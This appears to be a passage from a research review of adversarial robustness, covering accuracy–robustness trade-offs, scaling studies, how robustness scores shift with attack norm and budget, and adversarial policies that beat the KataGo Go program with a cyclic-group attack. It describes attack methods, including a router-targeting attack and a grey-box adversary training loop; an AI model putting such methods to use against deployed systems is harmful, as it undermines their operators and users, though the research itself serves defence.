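On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, raising the weight across the whole range lowers clean accuracy by a quarter of a point. The clean accuracy lost per point of robust accuracy gained therefore depends on both the task and how robust the network already is.

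### Are real image classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image classes don't overlap in the way the artificial tasks require. They call classes r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such classes, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

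Yang and colleagues measured the separation between classes in four datasets, using the ℓ∞ norm. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by 0.212, or about 54 brightness steps, which is nearly seven times the usual attack budget of 8. For SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they left out three duplicate or very noisy examples and found a minimum separation of 0.094, three times the budget. They conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification.

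The measurements are weaker evidence than they appear, because two images are far apart in ℓ∞ if even one colour value differs greatly. The artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 of its inputs, any two with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 noisy features, which is over 60 times the attacker's budget of 0.06. A classifier built around those inputs could be both accurate and robust on all of them, but no classifier can be both on new inputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover particular datasets and don't prove that a perfect classifier exists for the whole distribution.

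Experiments by Yang and colleagues support a practical explanation for the loss of ordinary accuracy: robust training generalises poorly. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled about 93% of attacked training images correctly, but only 43.5% of attacked test images. The researchers then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%, so at least part of the original loss was avoidable. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4.

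### Too little training data

A network may overfit because robust classification needs more examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues prove this need in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for two classes of Gaussian data in d dimensions. They set the noise so that one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. To reach 1% robust error under an ℓ∞ budget ε, a simple averaging method needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. The proven minimum for any method is smaller only by a factor of log d.

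For a fixed budget, the extra data needed therefore grows with the square root of the dimension, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image of the usual size. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so these numbers show only how the requirement grows. With enough examples, the classifier in this model has at most 1% error with or without an attack, so robustness reduces accuracy very little. That is the main difference from the task with one strong feature, where extra data doesn't help.

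The result also depends on the distribution of the data. Schmidt and colleagues study a second model in which every feature is either +1 or −1. A classifier can round each attacked value to the nearer of the two, which removes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. MNIST images are almost entirely black and white, which may explain why robustness is so easy to achieve there.

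Experiments on real images suggest that, as training data increases, the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training first grows and then shrinks. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when they used the full datasets. With tens of millions of synthetic images, far more than those datasets contain, WideResNet-70-16 recovered about eight points of clean accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of training data is important.

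### Too small a network

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a reason why robust networks may have to be very large. If a network with p adjustable weights fits n noisy training examples in d dimensions with error below the noise level in the labels, its Lipschitz constant (the maximum rate at which its output can change with its input) is at least on the order of √(nd/p). Keeping this constant small therefore takes roughly nd weights, whereas roughly n are enough just to fit the examples.

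The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Such a function matches n random labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For at least one of them to have a good chance of matching the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

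Bubeck and Sellke apply this to ImageNet in a calculation they call highly speculative. They guess that the effective dimension of the images is about a hundredth of the number of pixel values, and estimate that a good robust network would need 10 to 100 billion weights. Robust ImageNet networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. For MNIST, the same method predicts 1 to 10 million weights. Mądry and colleagues' experiments had reached about 90% robust accuracy with 200,000 weights and 95% with 3 million.

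The theorem also assumes noisy labels and weights of limited size, and it measures change in ℓ2. Because the theorem concerns fit to the training data, it doesn't guarantee that a large enough network will be robust on new images, and the bound doesn't apply if training stops before the network fits the noise. Without isoperimetry, the known bound is weaker. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a minimum of order √(n/p) for any bounded data, without the factor d. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites later work that extends the law from squared error to losses common in classification.

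Results from the largest adversarially trained networks are consistent with the idea that scale reduces the loss of ordinary accuracy. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang and Li (2024) trained a very large vision transformer on about a billion web images and then on ImageNet. The network reached 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy, compared with 78.80% and 62.12% for the most robust ImageNet network in Bunzel's comparison. Wang and Li increased both the amount of data and the size of the network, so we can't tell from this result which mattered more.

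### The cost in published networks

The measured loss of accuracy depends on which ordinary network a robust one is compared with, so Bunzel compares the 186 robust networks with several references. These include the best and the median accuracy of the ordinary networks listed on Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. Bunzel also compares each robust network with the best ordinary one published by the same year.

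Comparisons with these references mix the effect of robust training with the effect of differences in design. The architecture-matched reference is instead the published accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture. Bunzel found no such figure for 94 of the 184 matched networks, so the reference for those is the accuracy of a related architecture. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

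| Setting | Against the best | Against the median | Architecture-matched | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 networks) |

The architecture-matched cost is thus 3.5 to 17.5 points on average, or 4.0 to 14.0 where the match is exact. The higher CIFAR-100 figure is probably too large. Bunzel reports that the leading CIFAR-100 network, with 75.13% clean accuracy, scores 20.21 points below its stand-in, which implies that the stand-in scores 95.34%. Bunzel gives the same accuracy for this stand-in, WideResNet-40-8, on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the cost 5.6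 points.

Other features of the comparison make the loss of ordinary accuracy look smaller. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks were trained on extra data that their ordinary counterparts may not have had. The ordinary ImageNet accuracies come from networks trained with an older recipe, although better recipes exist. A fairer comparison would require training each architecture twice on the same data, once with attacks and once without.

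The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks on ImageNet has narrowed over time. The average robust network from 2019 was 25.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary network of its time. By 2024 the difference was 13.7 points. Wang and Li's network, which isn't among Bunzel's 186, has a clean accuracy of 83.9%. That is 7.1 points below the best ordinary network but 1.3 points above the median one.

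### The effect of the training method

Even with the same starting network, the loss in clean accuracy can depend heavily on the training method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies networks that identify where a photograph was taken by finding the best match in a collection. One network lost 9.5 points of clean accuracy in three passes through the training data with plain adversarial training, but 2.2 points with a method designed to preserve the original network's performance.

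The new method later reached 47.3% robust accuracy while losing 4.6 points of clean accuracy. Plain adversarial training surpassed that robust accuracy only after losing 14.3 points, although it eventually reached 56.1%. Much of the usual loss in clean accuracy was therefore avoidable at moderate robustness, but neither method reached the highest robustness without a large loss.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on a mixture of unaltered images and attacks of different sizes had 94.19% clean accuracy, less than two points below the ordinary version's 96.0%. Its accuracy was 82.62% against changes of up to 2/255 and 48.27% against changes of up to 8/255. It therefore lost little clean accuracy but was much less robust than the best networks at the standard budget of 8/255.

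### Scaling up adversarial training

If data and network size are the bottleneck, it should be possible to predict how much more of each would close the gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the loss with a formula of the form

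loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the training runs, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D. They let E and B depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

With good synthetic images, the formula implies that N and D should increase at about the same rate, so ten times as much computation calls for roughly three times as much of each. Bartoldson and colleagues used this rule to train a network with 79 million weights that reached 71.59% robust accuracy. The previous best network of the same basic design reached 70.69% with the same amount of computation and 267 million weights. The team's largest network, the CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench, reached 73.71% with higher clean accuracy than the previous best, so robustness improved without a loss of clean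 accuracy.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their largest network took over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation across so many orders of magnitude could easily be wrong, and it applies only to this type of network and training. Better methods could change both the ceiling and the computation required.

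To estimate human performance, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy was 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because too few people could still recognise the original class, or too few could do so confidently. GPT-4 also took part as a fourth labeller. On 39% of the invalid images, most people made the same mistake as the network, often because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

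The human estimate is not a worst case for people, because the attack targeted the network. It is also imprecise, because there were only three labellers, all from the research team. Still, the invalid images weaken the argument based on well-separated classes. CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes are at least 54 brightness steps apart, yet a change of 8 steps can make some of them look like another class. The distance between existing photographs doesn't show how close each one is to other possible images that people would label differently.

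*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a more encouraging trend. Across 36 vision models, average attack success fell by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. But that average covers random changes, masks, corruptions and unusual renderings of objects, with no attacks that follow a network's gradient, so it is weak evidence about the worst case.

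Adversarial training may require less computation relative to original training as language models get larger. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the computation needed to bring a strong attack's success rate below 10% on models trained to recognise spam. This computation grew with model size N as N^0.60, more slowly than the computation used for original training. It fell from about 0.3% of the original training computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. These figures cover a simple classification task and one training recipe, and they measure computation, not lost accuracy.

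### Combining an ordinary and a robust network

Developers can also recover clean accuracy without retraining by running two networks on each image. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) takes a weighted average of the class probabilities from an ordinary network and a robust one. The method relies on the robust network being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even under attack. A simple transformation with three adjustable numbers widens this difference in confidence.

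Suppose the robust network has 60% of the weight and the ordinary network puts its whole 40% on a single label. The combined prediction matches the robust network's whenever the robust network gives its top label a probability more than 0.4/0.6, or about 67 percentage points, above that of every other label. With a lead that large, even an attacker who completely controls the ordinary network can't change the prediction. When the lead is smaller, the ordinary network's output can change the prediction, which usually improves accuracy if nobody is attacking.

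Compared with the best single robust network on CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points, to 83.08%, and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points, to 41.80%. It reached 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 81.48% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy on ImageNet. The robust scores come from AutoAttack and from attacks that the researchers adapted to MixedNUTS. There is more reason to trust them than many such scores because MixedNUTS is provably robust on any image where its robust network scores the top class far enough above the others under every allowed change.

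But most of the recovered answers are not robust. They come from images on which the robust network has low confidence and the output comes from the ordinary network, which an attacker can easily fool. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy lost to robustness fell by almost eight points, and the robustness gap therefore grew from about 33 points to 41.

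## How robustness scores change with the attack that is assumed

Robust accuracy is itself a benchmark score, and it depends on the norm, the budget and the attacks used to measure it. Changing any of these can change which network ranks first.

### Robustness curves

One remedy is to report robust accuracy at every budget. An image's failure distance is the size of the smallest change that makes the network mislabel it, or zero if the network already mislabels it. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with a failure distance greater than ε. Plotting this share against ε gives the robustness curve, which *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed as a replacement for scores at a single budget. The curve starts at the network's clean accuracy and falls or stays level as ε increases.

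Two curves can cross. Suppose two networks label the same four images correctly, with these failure distances in brightness steps:

| Network | Failure distances | Robust accuracy at ε = 4 | Robust accuracy at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 12, 12 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 100% | 0% |

B would seem perfectly robust if tested only at the smaller budget, and not robust at all if tested only at the larger one. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, give an example with the same scores. They also prove that, for any two sets of budgets with none in common, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

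The same reordering occurs in trained networks. Risse and colleagues used PGD to compare small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained in different ways. Each network had two convolutional layers. The table gives the networks' robust accuracy at three ℓ∞ budgets.

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
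| Wide margins with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins in two norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first of the four at the smallest budget, third at the middle one and last at the largest. All three budgets are within the usual range for CIFAR-10. Yet Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results for only one budget.

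A fixed budget can also distort training. A method that moves decision boundaries just beyond the benchmark's budget scores well but leaves the network fragile to slightly larger changes. Risse and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in an MNIST digit network trained to resist changes of up to 0.1, whose robustness curve bent at about that budget.

### The attack frontier and unstable rankings

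PGD needs a separate run for each budget on the curve. A minimum-norm attack such as FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, estimates an image's failure distance in a single run. Scionis and colleagues adapted PGD to do the same by letting the search radius vary. The radius shrinks towards the smallest harmful change found so far when the attack succeeds, and grows when it fails. As with any attack, the resulting curve is an upper bound on the true one.

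Different attacks work best on different images, so Scionis and colleagues keep the smallest distance that any attack in their pool finds for each image. If one attack finds distances of 5 and 9 on two images and another finds 7 and 6, the combined result is 5 and 6. The resulting curve, which they call the attack frontier, is the lowest that the pool can produce.

Running the entire pool of attacks takes a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues selected smaller sets that come close to the frontier within 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the network per image. They tested these sets on 13 networks they had not used for the selection. The largest set came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on all 13 networks in ℓ1, on 12 in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞. This comparison somewhat favours the new sets, because the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks.

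At AutoAttack's standard budgets, the two methods gave similar scores. Robust accuracy measured with the new set was lower by an average of 1.5 points in ℓ2 and 0.6 in ℓ1, and higher by 0.2 in ℓ∞. AutoAttack's scores for these networks are therefore fairly accurate there, but they don't cover accuracy at other budgets.

Networks' robustness rankings often change with the attack budget. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 networks and ten ImageNet networks at ten budgets. Seventeen of the CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two under ℓ∞.

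These counts probably exaggerate the practical problem. At very large budgets nearly all networks score close to zero, so small differences can move a network several places in the ranking, and each score comes from only 1,000 images. But some networks with a large lead at one budget fall behind at a larger one. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ changes has 70.3% robust accuracy, while another trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes has 58.9%. The second network leads at larger budgets.

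Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index to rank networks without choosing a budget. For each image, they take the largest failure distance among the compared networks. These distances give a curve called the defence frontier. A network's index is the area under its curve divided by the area under this frontier.

The area under a robustness curve equals the average failure distance. In the four-image example, the average is 7 for A and 6 for B. The largest distances on the four images are 6, 6, 12 and 12, which average 9. Dividing by 9 gives A a score of 78% and B a score of 67%.

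A ranks first on the index even though B is the better choice against an attacker limited to 4 brightness steps. The index gives equal weight to every budget up to the point where the frontier reaches zero, instead of relying on one chosen budget. Some of those budgets may be large enough to change what a person sees, as even 8 steps did for some images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study.

The weighting affects the rankings. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest ℓ∞ index, 87.7%, is third at the standard budget, where its robust accuracy is 66.7% and the two networks ahead of it have 67.9% and 67.8%. The index also depends on which attacks are used. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, so a network that masks its gradients could rank higher than it should.

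### Changing the norm

Switching to a different norm can change a score much more than using a better attack does. The table gives robust accuracy for five of the CIFAR-10 networks that Scionis and colleagues tested, at the usual perturbation budget for each norm.

| Network trained against | ℓ1, budget 12 | ℓ2, budget 0.5 | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 changes | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
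| ℓ2 changes (ResNet-18) | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ℓ∞ changes (ResNet-18) | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| ℓ∞ changes (highest ℓ∞ index) | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| All three | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change 12 colour values over their full range, or all 3,072 values by about one brightness step each. The network with the highest ℓ∞ index withstands ℓ∞ attacks on two thirds of images, but withstands ℓ1 attacks on fewer than one in twelve. Of the two ResNet-18 networks, both from the same research team, the one trained against ℓ2 changes is about ten times as accurate under ℓ1 attack as the one trained against ℓ∞ changes.

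The ℓ2-trained network also has the highest worst score of the five, 43.6%, ahead of the network trained against all three norms. Their training recipes differ in other ways, so this does not show that ℓ2 training is the better method.

Comparisons between norms also depend on the budget set for each. Researchers mostly agree on the budgets for CIFAR-10, but not on those for ImageNet. Scionis and colleagues use 40 for ℓ1 and 3 for ℓ2, while *RAMP* (2024), which presents a method for training against several norms, gives 255 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2 as the standard values. Because the ℓ1 budgets differ more than sixfold, a statement that an ImageNet network is weakest in ℓ1 means little without the budgets.

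In *AUTO-ART*, which describes an automated testing framework, Talluri (2026) reports the robust accuracy of ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench under several kinds of attack. On average, a network's mean score over these kinds was 12.3 points below its ℓ∞ score, and its score under the worst kind was 23.5 points below. The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst case, but the results section puts that gap at 11.2 points.

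The results of Scionis and colleagues suggest a much larger drop. They tested 12 CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ changes, one of which had no robust accuracy in any of the three norms. For the other 11, accuracy was 36 to 59 points lower under the ℓ1 attacks than under the ℓ∞ attacks, averaging about 51 points lower. Talluri used ℓ1 budgets of at most 10 and a single ℓ1 attack, which may explain much of the difference. In both sources, networks trained against ℓ∞ changes are weakest in ℓ1 at these budgets, but 23.5 points is not a reliable estimate of the drop.

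### Withstanding several norms at once

An attacker who can choose the norm will use whichever one works on a given image. Union accuracy, the share of images that a network labels correctly under all the attacks, measures robustness to this attacker. It can't exceed the network's lowest score in any single norm, and it is lower than that score if attacks in other norms succeed on additional images.

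Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, tried to raise union accuracy with a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers have several versions and a small component called a router picks one for each input. They started with one network trained against ℓ1 changes and another trained against ℓ∞ changes, then trained a path of intermediate networks between the two sets of weights. They took specialists from points along this path to handle unaltered images and each norm.

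The table compares their network with the better of two earlier methods on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union | Union, best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 58.34% | 28.40% | 36.48% | 19.71% | 18.23% | 15.86% |
| ImageNet-100 | 73.58% | 67.62% | 54.34% | 41.96% | 39.65% | 37.52% |

The gap between clean and union accuracy is about 40 points on CIFAR-100 and 34 on ImageNet-100. Almost all of it comes from ℓ∞ attacks, since adding the other two norms lowers accuracy by only one or two more points.

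Even the union scores overstate robustness. Zhang and Wang also designed an ℓ∞ attack that pushes the router towards the ℓ1 specialist and makes that specialist fail. It reduced accuracy to 14.58% on CIFAR-100 and 38.18% on ImageNet-100. If the union includes this attack, union accuracy can be no higher than these figures, and the advantage over the best earlier method disappears on CIFAR-100 and shrinks to less than a percentage point on ImageNet-100.

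The same experiment shows that a standard robustness score can rise while worst-case accuracy falls. When Zhang and Wang allowed more specialised experts on ImageNet-100, accuracy under AutoAttack in ℓ∞ rose from 41.96% to 47.53%. Accuracy under the attack on the router fell from 38.18% to 15.67%, so a tester who ran only AutoAttack would have preferred the more vulnerable network.

### Attacks outside the usual norms

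Small rotations, colour shifts and distortions can change many pixels by large amounts without changing what an image shows. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 defences against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Besides ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, the attacks included colour shifts, small movements of pixels, elastic distortions, changes to JPEG-compressed data and changes limited by a learned measure of visual similarity.

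Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues divide a network's accuracy under each attack by that of a reference network trained against that attack. If a network scores 30% where the reference scores 60%, its competitiveness ratio is 50. The best average ratio across attacks was 67.76, but the best worst-case ratio was only 3.30, so every defence did worse than random guessing under at least one attack.

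Different networks ranked first for average and worst-case performance. The network with the best average score had 88.87% clean accuracy and was trained with extra data against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes. The network with the best worst-case score had 72.47% clean accuracy and was trained against changes limited by visual similarity. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. No defence averaged a ratio above 38.48 against elastic distortions.

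Dai and colleagues also trained networks against changes limited by visual similarity, and found that methods that help against attacks in a single norm did not reliably help. Training with a million synthetic images raised the average ratio but left the worst-case ratio about the same. Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case ratio. Networks with 18 or 34 layers generally did better than those with 50 or 101, possibly because the larger ones overfitted to the attack used in training.

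These results cover defences from 2023 and earlier. The worst-case ratio also depends on the strongest versions of the attacks in the benchmark, so it would probably improve if the designers removed those versions.

### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

All these scores measure how a network responds to altered versions of existing photographs. They do not directly measure how it responds to images far from any photograph in the test set. Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust ImageNet classifiers categorise such images the way people do, using the ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L networks whose robustness gaps they had reported.

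The researchers generated images with BigGAN, a network that produces pictures from a list of numbers. For each image, they chose two of the four classifiers and assigned each a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. A search procedure then adjusted BigGAN's input until each classifier gave a high probability to its own target class. The procedure did not use the classifiers' gradients, so gradient masking could not interfere with it.

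Reznik and colleagues used six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes. For each combination, they kept the three images on which the classifiers disagreed most, 1,008 in total. Sixty participants each chose between the two target classes for 168 images, so ten people judged each image.

On images designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each classifier matched individual participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The other participants' majority choice matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten participants agreed on an image, the classifiers matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

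Part of this result comes from how the images were selected. The two classifiers in each pair always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them matched each participant's answer. However people respond, each pair must therefore average 50% on its own images, and the average over the four classifiers must also be about 50%.

The selection did not force each classifier to score 50%. If one of them had categorised images as people do, it would have matched the participants on most images and the others would have scored below chance. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, with realistic variation between people, that classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the choices. The finding that none of the four did clearly better than the others is therefore informative.

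For the same reason, the near-chance figures do not estimate how often robust classifiers disagree with people on ordinary photographs. Even among these images, each classifier did better on those designed to make two other classifiers disagree, matching 64.6% to 72.0% of people's choices.

A fairer estimate comes from 17 other robust networks on RobustBench that Reznik and colleagues had not used to generate or select the images. On average, these networks agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks' agreement with a participant was therefore a little over half as far above chance as a second person's. The images were still unusually difficult, so the difference between networks and people could be smaller on ordinary images.

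More robust networks did not agree with people significantly more often, but with only 17 networks, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. All the networks came from a leaderboard for ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, so networks trained against other kinds of change might give different results.

Adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of natural images, so Reznik and colleagues do not count the network's disagreement with people as a failure of that training. A network can label a photograph of a lion correctly under every allowed change and still place the boundary between lions and race cars differently from people.

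## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Image classifiers are not clearly better than people at recognising images, so their failures under attack might come from a lack of skill. Go is a harder test of that explanation because the best Go programs are far stronger than any human player. If enough average skill made a program robust in the worst case, a weak opponent should almost never beat them.

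*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to expect robustness in Go. The board has 361 points, so an attacker has at most a few hundred legal moves each turn, while someone attacking an image classifier can alter thousands of values at once. Go is itself adversarial, so programs learn it against an opponent that tries to win. Go also does not force a choice between ordinary and robust performance, as some artificial classification tasks do.

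Theory gives a further reason. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised versions of self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself, provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, nobody can exploit an equilibrium strategy.

Both teams attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. Tseng and colleagues estimate that its 2022 version has a rating of about 5,120 when it uses 4,096 search steps per move. The highest human rating on record was 3,877. On the Elo scale these ratings use, the strongest human would win about one game in 1,300. The rating estimate for KataGo is rough because it links the results of many matches between programs.

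### Exploitability and non-transitivity

Exploitability measures how much an ideal opponent could gain from the weaknesses in a strategy. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for a game with N players as

e(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ [max uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)]

where π lists every player's strategy, uᵢ is player i's average payoff and π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies. The maximum runs over every strategy π′ᵢ that player i could use instead. The result is zero exactly when π is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two people always choose rock in rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Each averages 0 but could average 1 by switching to paper, so e is 1. If both choose at random with equal probabilities, no switch helps and e is 0.

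Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can compute the highest average score an opponent could get against KataGo. Any particular opponent's score is a lower bound on that maximum, just as a classifier's accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, two copies of KataGo that alternate colours average 0.5 against each other. An opponent that wins 97% of its games against KataGo therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a possible 0.5.

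High exploitability alone is unsurprising, because a perfect player would probably beat any existing program in nearly every game, and so might a program that trained for much longer. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured how much compute their attack needed and looked for non-transitivity, the pattern in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They found that their adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary. In over 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, the adversary earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. A rating system can't represent such a cycle because it gives each player a single number.

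### Training an adversary against a frozen program

KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, adding one position to the tree at each step. KataGo then usually plays the move the search has explored most. It learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself.

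The adversary learns by nearly the same method, but it never plays itself. It plays a frozen copy of KataGo, called the victim:

1. When the adversary searches, it uses its own network for its own moves and a copy of the victim's network to predict the replies.
2. Training uses only the positions in which the adversary is to move, so that it learns to beat the victim instead of imitating it.
3. Once the adversary wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of the victim, or to one that searches more.

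This is a grey-box attack, meaning the adversary can run the victim's network on any position but can't read its weights or compute gradients through it. The adversary's own network has about 1 million weights, compared with KataGo's 47 million.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary set up positions in which KataGo passed too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple rule against such passes stopped this attack completely. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and this adversary found a different weakness.

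### The cyclic attack

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. The second adversary exploits KataGo's poor judgement of groups that form a ring:

1. The adversary builds a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo takes most of the rest of the board.
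3. The adversary occupies the last empty points next to the ring and captures it, which decides the game.

Even an amateur could save the ring, usually by capturing the small group inside it in time. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply just one move before the ring is captured.

The cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. Against the unpatched version, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 steps and 72% of 50 games at ten million steps. The last figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. At ten million steps, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took at most 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues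 later revised this to 10% because they estimated that KataGo's training had used more computation.

More search can help. Wang and colleagues found the last position in each of ten lost games from which KataGo could still have won, and 500,000 search steps were enough to find a winning move in eight of those positions. But in five positions from games that KataGo lost while using a million steps per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion steps.

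People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without having trained against either. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

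### Three definitions of robustness for an agent

A Go opponent may play any legal move, so the game has no natural equivalent of a perturbation budget. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose three other definitions of robustness.

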